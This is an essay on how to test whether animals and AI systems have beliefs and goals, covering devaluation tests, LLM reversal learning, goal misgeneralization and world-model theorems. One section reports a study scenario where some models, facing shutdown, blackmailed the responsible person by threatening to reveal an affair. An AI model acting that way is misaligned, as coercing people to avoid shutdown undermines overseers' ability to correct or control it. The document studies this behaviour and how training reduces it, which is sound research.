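John Donahoe and colleagues proposed that the lever itself might remind a rat of the food's value. A rat that no longer wants sugar would then find the sugar lever less attractive, without expecting anything from pressing it. One way to rule this out is to use a single object for both actions. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals* describes a task in which people tilt a vending machine to the left to get one item and to the right to get another. The experimenters then announce that one of the items is worth less. Participants see the same machine whichever way they tilt it, so the sight of it can't explain why they start tilting it the other way, and they have to remember which movement produces which item.

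A goal-directed animal can also fail the tests. Heyes and Dickinson discuss rats that had learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. Making the rats thirsty changed their behaviour only if they had previously consumed both the solution and dry food while thirsty. An experimenter who expected thirst to make the solution more attractive could easily conclude that the other rats were acting out of habit, when in fact they had not yet learned how good the solution was for a thirsty rat.

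Gillan and colleagues add that a person may fail the test because the habit is strong or because the pursuit of the goal is weak. They gave 90 people a game in which they paid one cent per choice for a chance to win gold or silver coins worth 25 cents. After 200 rounds, people learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless. The game continued but no longer showed the results of choices. People who were pursuing money should have stopped paying for the worthless coins. Those who stopped most reliably had tended, earlier in the game, to use their knowledge of where each choice usually led. People's tendency to repeat choices that had just won a coin did not predict whether they would stop.

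Allen and Bekoff also argue that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has a belief, since one can always change some other assumption instead. Heyes and Dickinson agree, but they insist that some results must count against explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. Otherwise we could say that a sunflower wants to face the sun. They accept that a belief or desire could cause behaviour that makes no sense given its content, but they say nobody has explained how we would distinguish such behaviour from behaviour with no belief or desire behind it.

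Passing both tests does not require the wide-ranging inferences that Stich expected of ordinary beliefs. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can have reasons for acting in one context even if they cannot use them elsewhere. She calls such contexts "islands of practical rationality". A rat may adjust its lever pressing intelligently when the food changes but make no other use of what it knows about the lever. This seems enough for the rat to have a goal in that context, though it is weak evidence that the rat would pursue the same goal by quite different means.

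### Language models and changing rewards

Reversal learning resembles devaluation, but it changes which action is rewarded rather than how much the reward is worth. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave such a test to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. In the prompt, a space explorer chooses between planets E and V. Each choice wins or loses 100 gold coins, and the aim is to collect as many as possible in 250 rounds. The prompt included a warning that the better planet might change and a list of all previous choices and results.

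At first, planet E paid off 80% of the time and V 20%. Later the chances became equal, or V became the better choice. The chances changed once a model had chosen the target planet in at least seven of its last ten rounds, or after 16 rounds if it hadn't. (When the chances were equal, the target was the planet that had been worse before.) In one version these changes followed a fixed cycle, and in the other Wang and colleagues chose each new state at random. They ran every model 200 times on each version and compared the results with data from people:

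| | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old favourite after a change | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3, fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3, random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models stayed with a planet more than 93% of the time after a win, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also stayed almost every time after a loss. On the fixed cycle it won only 84 rounds, while choosing at random would win 125 on average. Gemini-3 nearly matched people's total on the random version, although it was slower to abandon the old favourite. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can score well and still behave rigidly. But switching after a loss isn't always sensible, since even the better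 planet loses one round in five, so the time spent on the old favourite is better evidence of rigidity than the low rate of switching.

Like devaluation, this test changes something after a system has learned a successful action. But the coins kept the same value throughout, so the test gives no evidence about whether the models' choices depended on wanting them. It is closer to a test of the belief criterion, since a model has to update its view of what each planet offers. Even so, the models saw the result of every choice, so a system with no expectations about outcomes could gradually change its behaviour by repeating choices that had been rewarded and dropping those that hadn't.

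Researchers could turn the task into a devaluation test by borrowing from Gillan and colleagues. Planet E would give gold and planet V would give silver, and the model would learn this from its own choices. The researchers would then tell the model that the gold store is full, without mentioning either planet, and show it no more results. If the model switches to V at once, it has combined what it learned about the planets with the new value of gold. They should also run the test with silver devalued, in case the model switches after any message.

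Passing the test would be good evidence that the model's choices depended on an expected outcome and its value. However, that value would still come from the prompt's instruction to collect coins. The result would support the claim that the model had an instructed goal, but leave open whether it had any goal of its own.

### Instructed goals and standing goals

An instructed goal changes when the instruction changes, while a system keeps a standing goal across situations even when no instruction states it. A model that carries out any errand it receives may have a standing goal of doing what people ask, together with beliefs about what they have asked. Or it may simply turn instructions into actions, as the courier perhaps does. Success on new errands fits either explanation.

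The explanations predict different behavior when something prevents the system from complying. Suppose a slip is so smudged that the room number could be 1 or 4. If the robot has a standing goal of delivering parcels as people ask, it has a reason to find out which room they meant, even though the slip contains no instruction to do so. It might go to the office for another copy. If it only turns slips into movements, it will probably drive to the room whose number the smudge most resembles.

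But the engineers may have trained the robot to fetch a new copy whenever a slip is unclear, in which case fetching one is just another routine. The engineers would learn more by testing it with obstacles that never occurred in training, such as a printer with no paper or a slip in the wrong tray. By Bennett's reasoning about the alarm call, a standing goal is the simplest explanation if the robot responds suitably to many unrelated obstacles and its responses have nothing in common except that they help it deliver what people asked for.

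Another approach is to let a model choose its own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each round, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe. People explored gradually, differed widely in what they chose, and tried to learn recipes even though doing so earned no extra payment. Most of the models either kept using a single solution once they found it or performed surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were very similar.

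Since the prompt did not say which potion to brew, a model's choice could reflect a standing goal, such as succeeding in every round. It could also reflect a habit of repeating whatever worked last, or of picking a potion from a certain place in the list. Consistent choices could fit any of these explanations. To help tell them apart, one could change the order of the list, or tell the model that the potion it usually chooses has become useless and see whether it chooses another. The model was also still following an instruction, since the prompt told it to choose a potion and try to brew it.

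### The agent that ran past the coin

Training can also produce a standing goal that the designers did not intend. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun, where it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dealt skilfully with the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

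In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same rewards, so the levels did not determine which goal the agent should learn. Jabbar and colleagues made a similar point about unfair tests of language, in which several rules fit all the training data. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

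Bennett's triangle suggests another explanation, that the agent wanted the coin but falsely believed it was at the end. However, the coin was visible as the agent passed it, so an agent that wanted it should have changed course, unless it could not recognise a coin in an unusual place. A goal of reaching the end fits the behaviour better, but so does a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. To distinguish the goal from the habit, one could build levels in which the agent has to go left for a while to reach the right-hand end.

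Langosco and colleagues found a related failure in a game where agents collected keys to open chests. Only opening a chest earned a reward, but keys were scarce in training, so an agent that always collected keys did well. In levels with plenty of keys, the agents gathered far more than they could use. An agent that wanted to open chests and understood that keys were useful only for that should have stopped collecting them once it had enough. This is close to a devaluation test, and the agents did badly.

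Both cases make compositional generalization weaker evidence that a model has a particular goal. The CoinRun agent recombined its skills well in new levels, and an observer who scored only its running and jumping would have had no reason to doubt that it was trying to get the coin.

### How far do trained values carry over?

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale, because they want the values they train into a model to hold in situations that training did not include. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. A value that guides a model in many situations without appearing in the prompt would be a good candidate for a standing goal.

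*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional scenarios that tempted a model to do something wrong. In one, the model learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail that person. One reasoned that its main goal was to serve American interests and that it could not do so after being shut down. The scenario had given it this goal, so its wish to survive could have come from that instruction and the belief that a shutdown would stop it from following it. The blackmail is therefore weak evidence that the model had a standing goal of survival.

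Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Its rate of bad behaviour, averaged over three scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers contained more reasoning about ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate, broader audit.

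They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model trained on these conversations also did best in the broader audit. It had only advised other people in training, but in the tests it had to decide what to do itself. This is a kind of compositional generalization, in which the model applies a familiar value in an unfamiliar role. Success of this kind is much better evidence of a lasting value or goal than success on tests that nearly copy the training examples, which could come from a habit of refusing one type of temptation.

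The improvement may still involve beliefs as well as goals. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Such documents may affect a model's behavior by changing what it expects an AI to do. Even after this training, a model answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what it believed itself.

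Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that earlier training can also determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained models first on documents that discussed how the models should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour that were ambiguous in the same way as the CoinRun levels. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

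Experiments at OpenAI had less encouraging results. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. Kutasov and colleagues had found that the benefits of their documents survived further training. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement.

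Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published by another Anthropic team seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training carried over well and some hardly at all. A value that affects behaviour only in situations like those in training may still be a reason for acting there, like the context-bound reasons that Hurley attributes to animals. But anyone who calls it a standing goal should say in what range of situations the model has kept to it.

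## What success at combined goals proves about a model of the world

An agent that can carry out almost any combination of errands in a building presumably knows a lot about the building. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of combined goals, an observer can work out from its choices what each action leads to in each situation. This is the strongest formal support for the claim that systems which generalize in this way have something like beliefs. The theorem takes the agent's goals as given.

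People have long disagreed about whether competent behaviour needs a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine can act intelligently without one, because it can keep sensing the world directly. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had published a theorem in 1970 supposedly showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that proof is only a fixed rule from states to actions, which could assign the same action to every state, so a robot that always turned left might count as a model.

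### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. P_ss'(a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. Suppose the automatic door in corridor 3 of the courier's building opens on only 30% of attempts. If s is standing at the closed door, a is pressing the button, and s' is standing at the open door, then P_ss'(a) = 0.3. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation to all these probabilities with a known maximum error. They assume that the probabilities stay constant, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always fully observes the current state.

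A simple goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence, as in "eventually reach the rack, then eventually reach room 4", or with "or", where achieving either one is enough. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. Fetching a parcel from the rack for room 4 and then another for room 2 has a depth of 4.

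The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

With δ = 0.1, an agent has to succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 50% of the time. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings or training.

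### Long goals and immediate ones

Theorem 1 states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ), for n > 1.

For the door, with P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.068 of the truth at depth 101 and within 0.022 at depth 1,001. Even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the estimate is within 0.065 at depth 1,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 1,001 with δ = 0.1 would be about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the door as permanently shut.

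Theorem 2 concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To maximize the chance that the door is open at the next step, the robot needs to know that pressing the button works better than any other action, but not how often it works. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices cannot be used to narrow the range of any transition probability if the agent is of this kind. The same choices would be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effects, whatever those effects were.

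An agent's policy for a single long-term goal doesn't reveal much either. If the robot chooses among five actions in each of 20 states by looking only at its current state, it has 5²⁰ possible policies. Its policy for one goal therefore contains at most about 46 bits of information, which is far too little to determine hundreds of probabilities accurately. The theorem works because the agent does well at many different goals.

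### Finding where the choice switches

The proof uses either-or goals as bets. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, use a version that is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the robot has to try the door ten times, returning to the closed door after each attempt. Before it starts, it shows a green light or a red one. Green commits it to exactly r openings and red to exactly r + 1. Either result achieves the goal, so the robot should choose whichever is more likely. For a door that opens 30% of the time, the chances are:

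| r | Green: exactly r openings | Red: exactly r + 1 openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 12.1% | Red |
| 1 | 12.1% | 23.3% | Red |
| 2 | 23.3% | 26.7% | Red |
| 3 | 26.7% | 20.0% | Green |
| 4 | 20.0% | 10.3% | Green |

A perfect agent switches to green at r = 3 and stays with green for every higher r. The estimate is (3 + 0.5)/(10 + 1) = 0.318, close to the true 0.3. The formula comes from comparing the two columns. Exactly r openings is at least as likely as exactly r + 1 when

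(r + 1)(1 − P) ≥ (10 − r)P, which simplifies to P ≤ (r + 1)/11.

Choosing red at r = 2 therefore implies that P is at least 3/11 (0.273), and choosing green at r = 3 implies that P is at most 4/11 (0.364). The estimate is the midpoint of these two limits. With 100 attempts, the limits would be about 0.01 apart.

An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.2, the robot may show green at r = 2, because green's 23.3% chance is more than four-fifths of red's 26.7%. The estimate would then be 2.5/11 = 0.227. The robot can't switch as early as r = 1, because green's chance there is only about half of red's.

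Richens and colleagues used a choice between at most k openings and more than k. A perfect agent again switches at three, since the chance of at most three openings is 65%. The two methods have different error bounds. For this door and a failure rate of 0.1, they are:

| Attempts | Bound from Lu and colleagues | Bound from Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.153 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
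| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.015 |

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt counts as two steps and the light adds one. The bound from Lu and colleagues is tighter for short goals, but here it never falls below 0.026, however many attempts the goal includes. The bound from Richens and colleagues keeps shrinking as the goals get longer, provided that the agent's failure rate stays at 0.1.

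### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. They used a simpler set of bets, between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the door, the robot might choose between one opening and several failures in a row. One opening has a 30% chance, three failures in a row have a 34% chance, and four have a 24% chance. A perfect robot would therefore bet on three failures over one opening, but on one opening over four failures. Those two choices show that the door's chance of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318.

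The average error in the recovered probabilities fell as the agents had more training and the goals became deeper:

| Maximum goal depth | After 500 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee about any of them. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate over the test goals. This version also covers agents that choose partly at random.

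But these agents had explicit models. They estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates. The experimenters then recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices, without looking at the estimates. The experiment shows that the method can find a model known to be there. It isn't evidence that an agent built without an explicit model would develop one.

Increasing the goal depth from 50 to 600 hardly reduced the error for the agents with the least training. The method was probably recovering these agents' own mistaken estimates accurately. That would support using it to find beliefs, since beliefs can be false.

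### Imperfect agents know the world in pieces

Theorem 1 suggests that an agent with any failure rate below 1 will reveal an arbitrarily accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Lu and colleagues prove that a large class of imperfect agents cannot reach this limit. The class consists of agents that always make the same choice in a given state with a given goal, regardless of what happened earlier, and that do worse than the best possible agent on at least one goal.

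Suppose such an agent achieves some goal only 95% as often as the best possible agent. A deeper goal could require it to achieve the first one 14 times, returning to the start each time. It would then succeed at most 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, as often as the best agent. With more repetitions, its relative success approaches zero. No agent in this class can therefore meet a fixed failure rate below 1 for goals of every depth. Theorem 1 still applies to these agents at any fixed depth where they do well enough. The proof doesn't cover agents that use memory, although repeated small shortfalls would presumably hurt them too.

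Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They offer the agent the whole series of bets about that transition. If the agent's failure rate is below a chosen level, each choice limits what the transition's probability could be. They certify the transition if its true probability lies within all the limits. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent found the key and opened the door by nearly the best route, but often went round in circles when its task was to write on the paper.

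Engineers need the true probability, or a good estimate of it, for the certification step, so they can't learn anything new about the door from it. They can learn where the robot's choices reflect accurate information. This piecemeal approach suits beliefs better than requiring a complete model, because the robot could have a true belief about the door in corridor 3 and be badly wrong about the lift.

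### When the agent can't see everything

In the original theorem, the agent always observes the complete state of its environment. If a barrier stands in corridor 3, the robot sees it from anywhere in the building. The agent never has to remember or infer how things currently are, so the theorem is about knowledge of what actions would do. But much of what people call belief is about the present state of things they can't see.

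*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with incomplete information. It also allows agents to choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. This limit is necessary for this kind of proof because an agent that always tossed a coin between green and red could fail half the time without revealing anything.

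Success in this extension depends on the real states, whether or not the agent can observe them. As Cifuentes acknowledges, an agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, it can do as well as possible by choosing the right first action and then moving at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually return to the door and press the button. It uses its knowledge of the environment only to choose the first action. If the goals were instead about what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could perform perfectly without knowing how the world works. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

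Nayebi looks at what a successful agent must remember. Suppose the courier passed corridor 3 this morning and is now back at the depot, which looks the same whether or not the corridor had a barrier. The engineers ask it to bet on whether it would meet a barrier in corridor 3. If its memory were the same in both cases, it would bet the same way in both and do badly in at least one. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two cases. Nayebi calls this "belief-like memory", and it is closer to an ordinary belief about corridor 3 than a table of transition probabilities is. The argument covers only differences that the test goals depend on.

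Goyal and Yadav provide a third extension in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so the tester can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly. They recover a model of what the agent will observe, but not of the hidden states behind its observations.

None of these models is enough to answer every question about causes. Suppose the door opens 30% of the time when the robot presses the button and 30% of the time when it knocks. Nayebi shows that probabilities like these don't determine whether knocking would have worked on an occasion when pressing failed.

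### Information that the agent may never use

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also say the theorem doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but the later title, *General agents contain world models*, is closer to what they proved.

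A lookup table can contain information that is never available to the system using it. Suppose the robot chooses its lights from a table with ten rows, one for each value of r from 0 to 9. The first three rows contain "red" and the other seven "green". Someone who reads the whole table can work out from where the rows change to "green" that the door opens between 27% and 36% of the time. But the robot reads only one row for each goal, so nothing in it uses the position of that change, and no row records how often the door opens.

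The robot could have a similar table for every other transition and wander at random after choosing its light. By Cifuentes's argument, it would do as well as possible on every goal the proof needs. An observer could recover a complete world model from its choices, yet the robot couldn't use that information to find a shortcut to room 4.

A table for *all* goals of a given depth is much less plausible, because the number of goals grows extremely fast. For the same reason, no agent could practise more than a tiny fraction of them. The theorem requires success but doesn't distinguish between goals that occurred in training and new ones, so compositional generalization adds evidence. Success on held-out goals counts against a table, as it did with the courier's 60 rows, and suggests that the agent works out its choices from information that many goals share. By Theorem 1, those choices also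 match the real transition probabilities.

Even then, the shared information may have only a narrow use. A robot could pass all the tests with the lights by storing the rule "red below 3, green otherwise" for this door. To find out whether it has a belief about the door, the engineers could repair the door so that it opens 90% of the time, and let the robot discover the change by trying the door. A perfect agent's switch from red to green would then move from r = 3 to r = 9. If the robot also starts taking corridor 3 when it is in a hurry, it probably uses a single record for both its bets and its routes. If only the lights change, the record affects only its bets, much like the edited facts that language models could state but not use.

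Researchers who can access a network's internal activity can also test directly whether an agent uses the information represented there. They change a representation and check whether the agent acts as though the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular as evidence that a world model exists, because it assumes that the agent will respond sensibly to the change. The objection is weaker when researchers are testing whether the agent uses the information, because a sensible and specific response is then what they are testing for.

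### Beliefs, goals and competence have to be inferred together

Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent is trying to achieve, derives a goal from behaviour and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from behaviour and a goal. Each method needs two of the three, so an observer who has only the behaviour can't use any of them. This is the formal counterpart of Bennett's point that we can explain any action if we are free to choose both the belief and the desire.

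In the coloured-lights example, a mistake about the robot's goal leads to a mistake about its world model. Suppose the robot has the right probability for the door, 0.3, but values a success under the red light twice as much as one under the green. At r = 3, it chooses red because doubling red's 20.0% chance of success gives 40.0%, which is more than green's 26.7%. It still narrowly prefers red at r = 4 and switches to green at r = 5. An engineer who thinks the robot cares only about achieving the stated goal would estimate the robot's probability for the door at 5.5/11 = 0.5.

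The robot's choices are exactly those of a robot that values both successes equally but takes the probability to be 6/13, or about 0.46. The reason is that its choice depends only on

(value of a red success ÷ value of a green success) × P/(1 − P).

Doubling the value has the same effect as doubling the odds, so no number of these bets can distinguish the two explanations. The theorem excludes the biased robot by assuming a low failure rate. At r = 4 the robot succeeds only about half as often as it could. But to notice this, the engineers must already know roughly how the door behaves, or try both options many times.

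Leonard Savage's 1954 representation theorem derives both beliefs and desires from choices. Savage proved that someone whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximising expected value, with a definite set of probabilities and values. But the theorem requires preferences among all the available gambles, and a policy reveals far fewer. It also fixes the probabilities only on the assumption that a prize is worth the same whichever event delivers it, which is false of the robot that prefers red.

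Savage's theorem also doesn't require the probabilities to reflect the real world. Richens and colleagues note that one can assign a world model and a set of values to an agent that acts at random, even if it has learned nothing. For instance, it might count as indifferent between all outcomes. Interpretivists would ask whether that is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Richens and colleagues' own theorem avoids the problem by requiring the agent to actually succeed, but the model it recovers is therefore always approximately true. This means the theorem can't reveal a false belief, such as the courier's belief that corridor 3 is blocked after a false sensor reading.

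Richens and colleagues describe another version, which assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own world model*. The same method then recovers that model, including its errors. This could help us find out what an agent believes once we have other reasons to think it has beliefs. It can't supply those reasons, because it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it.

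We also don't know how competent the agent is. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals in the real world, they can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour counts as good. Suppose the courier always takes a long detour to room 4. It may believe that corridor 3 is usually blocked, or it may have an accurate map and plan badly. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about uncertified transitions, where they can't tell bad planning from a bad model.

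The problem is smaller for instructed goals, since engineers can check the robot's success against the instructions on its slip. If the robot does well on thousands of different slips, the theorem describes the information in its choices well. Engineers can't use the theorem to identify standing goals, because Richens and colleagues' method recovers the same world model from any two robots with the same policy, even if only one of them wants to help people.

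## What counts as a belief or a goal, and how much recombination then proves

Suppose the courier robot has passed every test so far. It finds its way through new combinations of rooms and blocked corridors, and it uses a single record of each corridor for deliveries, photographs and bets. When its sensor gives a false reading, it makes the errors a mistaken person would. According to the last step of the argument, its record of corridor 3 is a belief, because anything that functions as a belief is one. Philosophers disagree about that, and their answers affect how much the robot's success on new combinations proves.

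### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretivism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour. Donald Davidson developed it by imagining someone who has to work out a stranger's beliefs and language together, from behaviour alone. He thought that a fully informed interpreter would know everything the stranger believed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Daniel Dennett's version, on which any system whose behaviour we predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

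In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald give three tests of whether beliefs and desires explain behaviour well. The explanation has to be accurate, apply in a wide range of circumstances that we can identify independently, and be easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the second test, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants this. By contrast, if we say that someone buys coffee because they want it, we can also predict that they will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow.

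Success on new combinations means that the explanation covers more circumstances. If the courier made detours only on trips it had practised, a list of those trips would explain its behaviour just as well. But it also makes the right detours on new trips, and it drives towards the barrier when its errand is to photograph the barrier. One belief, combined with different goals, explains all of this. For an interpretivist, such flexibility is part of having the belief. A few mistakes don't rule the belief out. Lederman and Mahowald point out that beliefs and desires don't explain why people shiver or make slips of the tongue either, but they explain enough of what people do.

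Critics object that interpretivism attributes beliefs too easily, since we could treat even a thermostat as a believer. Dennett replies that an explanation in terms of beliefs has to be better than one that treats the system as a physical object or a designed device. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because anyone who knows that it turns on the heating below a set temperature can already predict everything it does.

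Another objection is that the best explanation depends on who is explaining. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics without mentioning beliefs, and he argued that they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker who wants to buy shares can place the order by phone, by letter or in person. These are quite different physical events, but each is a way to buy the shares. On this reply, the pattern is real because many different means serve the same end, which is why interpretivists care about flexible behaviour.

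Dispositionalists identify beliefs with tendencies, whether or not anyone could interpret them. According to Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. A tendency includes what a model would do in cases that never arise, so testing the model on new combinations samples the tendency directly. Opponents reply that a tendency explains little. If we hear that a glass broke because it was fragile, we still don't know what made it fragile. Stalnaker also defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so several pairings of beliefs and desires can fit the same tendencies, as with the robot that preferred red lights.

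Eric Schwitzgebel also counts tendencies to have conscious experiences as part of belief, such as feeling surprised by a barrier in a corridor one thought was clear. On his view, a creature with all the other tendencies but no experiences would be a borderline case of a believer. If this is right, no amount of success on new combinations could make the courier a clear case of a believer.

### Block's machine

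Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a stored list, and used it to argue that behaviour alone can't make something intelligent. If its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour, the machine can discuss both John's love for Mary and Mary's love for John. But it stores the two conversations as separate entries and never uses the parts they share.

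The machine would pass any test of recombination that fits into an hour, but Block concluded that the only intelligence it showed was that of its programmers.

Lederman and Mahowald say that treating ELIZA, an early chatbot, as a lookup table explains its replies better than attributing beliefs to it, because the lookup table predicts its mistakes. An interpretivist might borrow this answer, which also works for the courier with 60 stored rows. It works less well for Block's machine, which makes no mistakes until the conversation outlasts its list. The list would also be hard to use. If a person could say any of 1,000 things at each turn, a list for ten turns would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, entries, so beliefs and desires would be a far more convenient way to predict the machine's replies.

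An interpretivist can either accept that Block's machine has beliefs, which is implausible, or add a condition about what happens inside a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call versions with such extra conditions "supplemented" interpretivism. David Lewis's version leaves room for them because, as Chalmers explains, Lewis's interpreter may use all the physical facts about the stranger, while Davidson's may use only behaviour. An interpreter who could look inside the machine would see that every reply came from a search.

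Adding a condition seems the better choice, although it means giving up the idea that behaviour alone determines whether a system has beliefs and goals. Behaviour can still be very good evidence. No real computer could store 10³⁰ conversations, so a real system that can handle that many must be doing something other than looking up its replies in a list.

### Belief as an inner cause

Representationalists hold that beliefs and desires are internal representations that cause behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote three conditions for such states from Jerry Fodor. The states must have a meaning that we can evaluate, as when we call a belief true or false. They must have causal powers. And the generalizations that people ordinarily make about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. Behaviour is then evidence of belief as a fever is evidence of an infection, and in both cases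 one can occur without the other. Block's machine, for example, could talk about the blocked corridor without believing anything.

A representationalist takes success on new combinations mainly as evidence of reusable parts. Whether those parts are beliefs depends on what they represent and what they do, and researchers can sometimes check this. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%.

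The probes might have computed the position from a record of the moves, so they alone did not prove that the network kept track of the board. To test this, the researchers altered the network's apparent record of a square while it was running, and its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. In another experiment, they trained the network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well on those games.

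The network therefore has information about the board and uses it in new situations, which makes that information a good candidate for a belief. It is much less clear that the network has a goal, because it learned to predict legal moves, which doesn't require wanting to win. Researchers have also found that the network relies partly on many narrow rules, so its representation of the board may be less unified than the probes suggested.

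### Which inner states count?

A representationalist has to say which of a network's many internal states are beliefs. One answer is that a belief is a state that the rest of the system treats as true. This leads to a regress if treating a state as true requires another state that represents it as true, because that second state would have to qualify as a belief too. Fodor avoids the regress by appealing to causes. The courier's record of corridor 3 counts as a belief because of what it makes the robot do, given what the robot is trying to achieve, so no part of the robot has to read the record and agree with it.

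That role is very close to Stalnaker's description of belief. To find the right inner states, representationalists need much the same pattern of behaviour as their opponents do. They also require that an inner state with the right content produce the pattern.

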